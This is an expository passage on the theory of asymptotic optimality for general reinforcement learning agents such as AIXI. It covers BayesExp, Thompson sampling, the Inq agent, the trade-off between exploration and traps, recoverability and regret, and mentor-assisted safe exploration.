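Whether the weak version is possible depends on the discounting. Lattimore and Hutter show that it is impossible for $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$. Under this discount, half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$, so a thorough test of an alternative lasts from step $t$ to step $2t$. If the alternative gives a reward of 1/4 instead of 1/2, each such test lowers the agent's average value to 1/2 − 1/64 or less. A weakly optimal agent can therefore run only finitely many of these tests. It then misses a reward that it could get only by running another full test, which lowers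 its value by at least 1/8.

For geometric discounting, there is a policy that is weakly optimal with probability one. The agent uses the first environment in a fixed list that fits the history as its model, and acts on it. At step $n$ it also starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/n$, choosing its actions by coin toss for $\log n$ steps. The model changes only finitely often, because the true environment is on the list and always fits the history. If the final model led to poor decisions too often, a burst would eventually happen to follow the optimal policy for the true environment long enough to refute the model.

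"Sooner or later" can mean a very long time. With $\gamma_t=0.99^t$ and a horizon of 459 steps, bursts cover the whole horizon only after about $10^{199}$ steps, if the logarithm is natural. The policy is also incomputable. A diagonal argument like Putnam's shows that this is true of every deterministic weakly optimal policy.

### AIXI stops exploring

In 2010, Laurent Orseau refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau later showed that in any class containing all computable environments, every Bayes-optimal agent ends up with a permanent gap in some environment, which rules out all three versions.

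Leike gives a short proof that a Bayes-optimal agent can remain suboptimal forever. In a suitable environment, one action always gives reward 1/2, while the other, exploratory action leads to a stretch without reward that lasts for almost the whole effective horizon. An agent that explores at step $t$ therefore has a value of at most $1/t$. If a Bayes-optimal agent explored infinitely often, its true value at those steps would tend to zero, and by on-policy convergence its own estimate would too. But the true environment is deterministic, so its weight never falls below $w$, and the other action always has value 1/2 there. The agent's estimate therefore can't fall below $w/2$, so the agent must eventually stop exploring. A second environment behaves the same until then, but afterward gives reward 1 for the exploratory action. The agent never discovers this because it no longer explores, and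 its value stays 1/2 below the optimum.

With the dogmatic prior, AIXI fails on some reference machines. Orseau proved that for every reference machine, there is an environment in which AIXI fails. He calls this the "good enough effect" because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the effect with a small class. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the possibility that this step never comes and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to step $i$, and it discounts with $\gamma=0.9$. Trying action 1 once at step 0, and returning to action 0 if it fails, has an expected value of

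$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying. But suppose the agent also tries at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the step never comes is then 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most $\frac{102}{103}\times0.45+\frac{1}{103}\approx0.455$. The agent never tries again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent loses half of the available reward from then on.

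### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. It uses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls slowly to zero. The *information gain* of a policy is the amount by which it reduces the agent's uncertainty about the environment, measured as the entropy of the weights. BayesExp then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the largest information gain that any policy can be expected to achieve within the effective horizon, where the steps beyond the horizon carry a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the discount weight.
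2. If the gain exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, follow the most informative policy for that whole horizon, whatever it costs in reward.
3. Otherwise, take one step of the Bayes-optimal policy.
4. Return to the first step.

BayesExp is weakly optimal in any countable class, including classes of random environments, if the horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ does not shrink over time and $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$.

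A counting argument explains the second condition. If the prior has finite entropy $E$, the agent's expected total information gain is at most $E$. Each exploration phase before step $t$ has an expected gain of at least $\varepsilon_t$, so there are at most about $E/\varepsilon_t$ phases, which take $E\,H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ steps in total. If this number grows more slowly than $t$, the fraction of steps spent exploring tends to zero. With an entropy of 20 bits, a threshold of 0.01 bits and a horizon of 459 steps, the limit is 2,000 phases, or 918,000 steps. This limit holds on average over the prior, and in a particular environment of prior weight $w$ it can be $1/w$ times as large.

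### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the second method in 1933 for bandits. The version for general environments repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for an effective horizon.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments. Unlike the theorem on BayesExp, this result requires no condition on how the horizon grows.

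Leike explains the idea for deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment that promises too much, its rewards are lower than predicted, which is evidence against that environment. An environment that promises too little is harder to refute, because its predictions may be correct for everything the agent does while it believes in it. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent goes on drawing it from time to time. When it does, the rewards are higher than the pessimistic candidates predict. (Random environments need a different proof, because low rewards may just be bad luck.)

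The two-button machine from the earlier example shows how Thompson sampling differs from AIXI. A Bayes-optimal agent that gave a weight of 0.005 to the environment where the right button gives a reward of 1 never pressed that button. Thompson sampling draws this environment once in 200 draws on average. If each draw commits the agent for 459 steps, it first presses the right button after about 91,000 steps on average, and that press reveals whether the button gives the reward. With a weight of $2^{-20}$, the average wait is about 480 million steps, so the prior affects how long the agent takes to learn but cannot prevent it from learning.

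Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to acting as if each environment it samples were the true one. In Leike's counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a better reward may have become available at the end of a path that gives no reward along the way, so the agent must keep checking. If the better reward is not there, the agent would do best to turn back after its first step onto the path, but it continues because the reward is there in the environment it sampled. With $\gamma=0.9$, its value at that moment is at most 0.405, while the optimal value is 0.45, and this happens infinitely often.

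Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal. The 2016 theorem establishes only optimality in mean, which does not imply weak optimality, and Leike explicitly leaves the question open.

A third approach is to act as if the most favorable environment that is still plausible were the true one. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that this is asymptotically optimal in finite classes and in compact ones, which finitely many environments can approximate to any accuracy. For deterministic environments, the paper also bounds the number of steps at which the agent falls short of the optimal value by more than a given amount. Such a bound is possible in a finite class because each time the reward is lower than expected, the agent can rule out an environment. In the class of all computable environments, however, there are always more environments in which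 one more attempt would bring a large reward.

### The price in expected reward

Orseau's theorem implies that no agent can be both Bayes optimal and asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Leike's bandits show how much the choice between the two can matter. Each bandit has 101 arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of the other 100 arms gives 1, and the remaining 99 give 0. The agent considers each of those 100 arms equally likely to be the best.

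With $\varepsilon=0.001$, an agent that stays on arm 1 loses 0.001 per step. Thompson sampling always draws an environment in which some other arm pays 1, so it never pulls arm 1. It tries the candidates one after another and fails 49.5 times on average before it finds the best arm. (This assumes a new draw at every step, which is usual for bandits. If the agent committed itself to each draw for a whole horizon, every failure would cost a whole horizon of rewards.)

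| Steps | Loss from staying on arm 1 | Average loss of Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 49.5 |
| 49,500 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 49.5 |

Staying on arm 1 is clearly better over 100 steps, even though the agent never finds the best arm, but searching is better over a million. A Bayes-optimal agent with a million-step horizon and no discounting would therefore search too.

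Discounting makes the disagreement permanent. With $\gamma_t=0.99^t$, staying on arm 1 has a value of 0.999, while Thompson sampling has an expected value of 0.634. Leike shows that staying is Bayes optimal whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is about 0.0099 here. The calculation is the same at every step, so the Bayes-optimal agent never searches, even though it loses 1,000 in undiscounted reward over a million steps.

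The loss in expected reward can also be made as small as one likes. AIXI's mixture $\xi$ belongs to its own class, so a designer can include $\xi$ as a candidate with a prior weight of 0.999. Thompson sampling then follows the Bayes-optimal policy in all but about one draw in a thousand, and the weight of $\xi$ stays constant over time on average. The agent is still optimal in mean, but the weights of the other candidates are a thousand times smaller, so the agent may take about a thousand times as long to discover something the Bayes-optimal policy would never try.

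### Exploring by chance

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a strongly optimal agent, although Lattimore and Hutter had summarized their 2011 result by saying that no agent can be strongly optimal. The 2019 paper also covers a larger class of environments, which includes random ones.

The two results are compatible because Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function that assigns one action to each history, whereas the agent of Cohen and colleagues chooses its actions partly at random. In the 2011 proof, the agent's value is low at the start of a long run of downs because the run is already certain to happen. If the agent instead makes a new random draw at each step to decide whether to press down again, its value averages over all future draws, so a very unlikely run hardly lowers it.

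An agent can therefore explore forever even though its probability of exploring tends to zero. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores about 7 times in the first 1,000 steps and 14 times in the first million, and it never stops. But this schedule is too sparse for tests that take two or more exploratory steps in a row. The probability of exploring at both steps $t$ and $t+1$ is about $1/t^2$, and these probabilities have a finite sum, so such pairs eventually stop occurring.

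Cohen and colleagues solve this with an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). For every length $m$, Inq finds the $m$-step plan with the largest expected information gain, which they call an expedition. It also keeps track of the expeditions it could have begun at each of the last $m-1$ steps. Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. It takes the next action of each one with a probability proportional to its expected information gain, up to a limit of $1/(m^2(m+1))$, and otherwise takes the Bayes-optimal action.

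If the expected information gain from some $m$-step expedition kept exceeding a fixed amount, Inq would complete such expeditions with at least a fixed probability each time and gain unlimited information. This is impossible if the prior has finite entropy, which Cohen and colleagues ensure by making the weights fall slightly faster than $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Inq therefore ends up with accurate beliefs about the consequences of every $m$-step plan. The theorem requires a bounded horizon, so that plans of some fixed length account for nearly all of the value.

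Inq's guarantee is again only asymptotic. At each step, the probability that Inq follows a particular ten-step expedition is at most 1/1,100. Unless Inq takes the same actions for another reason, it completes the expedition with probability at most $4\times10^{-31}$.

### Trying the traps

To be optimal in every computable environment, an agent has to take seriously the possibility that something that has been harmful so far will lead to great rewards next time. Cohen and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem in their 2020 paper, where they call the main step the "Try Everything" lemma.

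A strongly optimal agent must try every computable way of acting infinitely often in a recurring situation, as long as its actual rewards stay below the maximum. If it has tried one of them exactly $n-1$ times, there is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the $n$-th attempt and then gives the maximal reward forever. An agent that never made that attempt could not tell the two environments apart, and would fail to approach the optimal value in the more rewarding one. It must therefore make the attempt, and the same argument holds for every $n$.

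The proof assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. Without this assumption, an agent might already receive nearly maximal rewards and have no reason to look for anything better. Cohen and colleagues add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq keep trying everything even without the assumption.

Suppose an event remains *accessible*, meaning that the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The lemma implies that the agent takes these opportunities infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is about 1%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. So with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem guarantees only that the event happens or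 that the opportunities become too rare to make up a fixed share of the agent's life.

Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event that the agent is destroyed, and call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They reason that a capable agent in the real world could lose this ability only by losing much else too, and concede that the word does not suit a chess program. In the theorem, the condition is only that the event becomes inaccessible, which could happen harmlessly if someone fenced off the danger. The theorem does rule out an agent that always has the danger within reach and is never destroyed by it.

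One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, though he might have been missing out on something great. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to try, and more than once. Leike's thesis states the dilemma in a form suggested by Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

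From this point of view, AIXI's failure to explore is easier to defend. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for an agent to decide that exploring more is not worth the risk. But whether AIXI's caution is justified depends on its prior. A dogmatic prior makes it stop exploring for no good reason, and another prior could lead it into a trap where it expects a reward.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

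Most work on reinforcement learning avoids the dilemma by assuming an ergodic Markov decision process, in which the agent can always return to any state. Several simple methods are asymptotically optimal under this assumption, including Thompson sampling and occasionally taking a random action. Even a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit. Leike explains that exploring a finite environment of this kind from scratch takes a fixed number of steps, which become a smaller share of the horizon as it grows. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can still stop the agent from exploring.

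Leike's notion of *recoverability* is more general and does not require finitely many states. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbf{E}^{\pi^*}\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right]-\mathbf{E}^{\pi}\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\right|\to0,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and the superscripts indicate which policy produced the history. The formula compares an agent that has acted optimally from the beginning with one that has followed the worst possible policy for $t-1$ steps. Both act optimally from step $t$ on, and the difference in their values must tend to zero as $t$ grows.

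Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discounting. Suppose an agent can always undo its mistakes, but doing so takes 100 steps without reward. The table shows these steps' share of the remaining discount weight.

| Steps so far | With $\gamma_t=0.99^t$ | With $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 100,000,000 | 63% | 0.5% |

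Under geometric discounting, recovery loses the agent just as much value after a hundred million steps as at the beginning, so the environment is not recoverable. The horizon grows under the other discount function, and this loss shrinks toward zero.

Recoverability links asymptotic optimality to *sublinear regret*, which means that the regret per step tends to zero. Regret counts undiscounted rewards from the first step, so it includes losses from early mistakes, which asymptotic optimality leaves out. Leike proves that an agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment, if the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than the time step $t$. Optimality in mean ensures that the agent eventually does nearly as well as possible from its current situation, and recoverability ensures that different earlier actions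 would not have left it in a much better one.

The proof then converts discounted values into ordinary sums. If the expected discounted shortfall stays below $\varepsilon$ from step $t_0$ on, the regret after $m$ steps is at most

$$t_0+\varepsilon(m-t_0+1)+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}H_m(\varepsilon).$$

For example, if $t_0$ is 10,000, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the horizon is 459 steps, the regret after a million steps is at most about 20,400, or 2% of the largest possible total. The theorem does not specify how large $t_0$ is, so it gives no rate at which the regret per step falls.

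Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in all recoverable environments, given a suitable discount function. However, a policy can have sublinear regret without being optimal in mean. For example, a policy that pulls the worse of two arms only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes just 20 such pulls in a million steps, but its gap from the optimal value at those steps never shrinks. Without recoverability, even the informed optimal policy may have linear regret, because it maximizes discounted reward and may accept a permanent loss later for a gain now.

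### Learning from a mentor

In an environment with traps, an agent needs information that it cannot safely collect by itself. In the HeavenHell example, the agent would avoid all regret if it could ask one question of someone who knows the right first action. In a 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues used this idea to build an agent called Mentee.

Mentee resembles Inq, but leaves exploration to a mentor. It keeps weights for the possible environments and for the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it calculates how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor act for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. When it chooses for itself, it acts Bayes-optimally. If both priors have finite entropy and the horizon is bounded, the probability of letting the mentor act tends to zero, and in the limit Mentee's value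 is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

The mentor need not be an expert, and Mentee may come to outperform it. In tests on a ten-by-ten grid, each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and it let the mentor act in about 7% of the steps. The test favors Mentee, since the other agents had no such mentor and could find the traps only by entering them.

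Mentee's guarantee also covers only the safety of its exploration, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may enter a trap while following its own policy. The theorem would still hold, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, and a mentor who starts inside a trap would do no better.

A limit on regret is a stronger guarantee, since an agent trapped early on would lose reward at every later step. Cohen and colleagues report such a result by Vanessa Kosoy for environments with finitely many observable states. Her agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there, and its regret is finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. This rule doesn't help an agent that keeps entering new states.

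*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends guarantees of this kind to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. The agent asks a mentor for help and transfers what it learns between similar states. Under standard assumptions from online learning, both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step and the share of steps at which it asks for help both tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues suggest that this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well and gradually stop needing help in an unfamiliar, unbounded environment where mistakes can be permanent and there are no resets.

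Their result covers far fewer environments than Mentee's, whose class contains every computable environment. It also relies on similarity between states. An agent that keeps meeting new states can stop asking only if it can apply old answers to them, and an old answer may be wrong for a dangerous state that resembles a safe one too closely.
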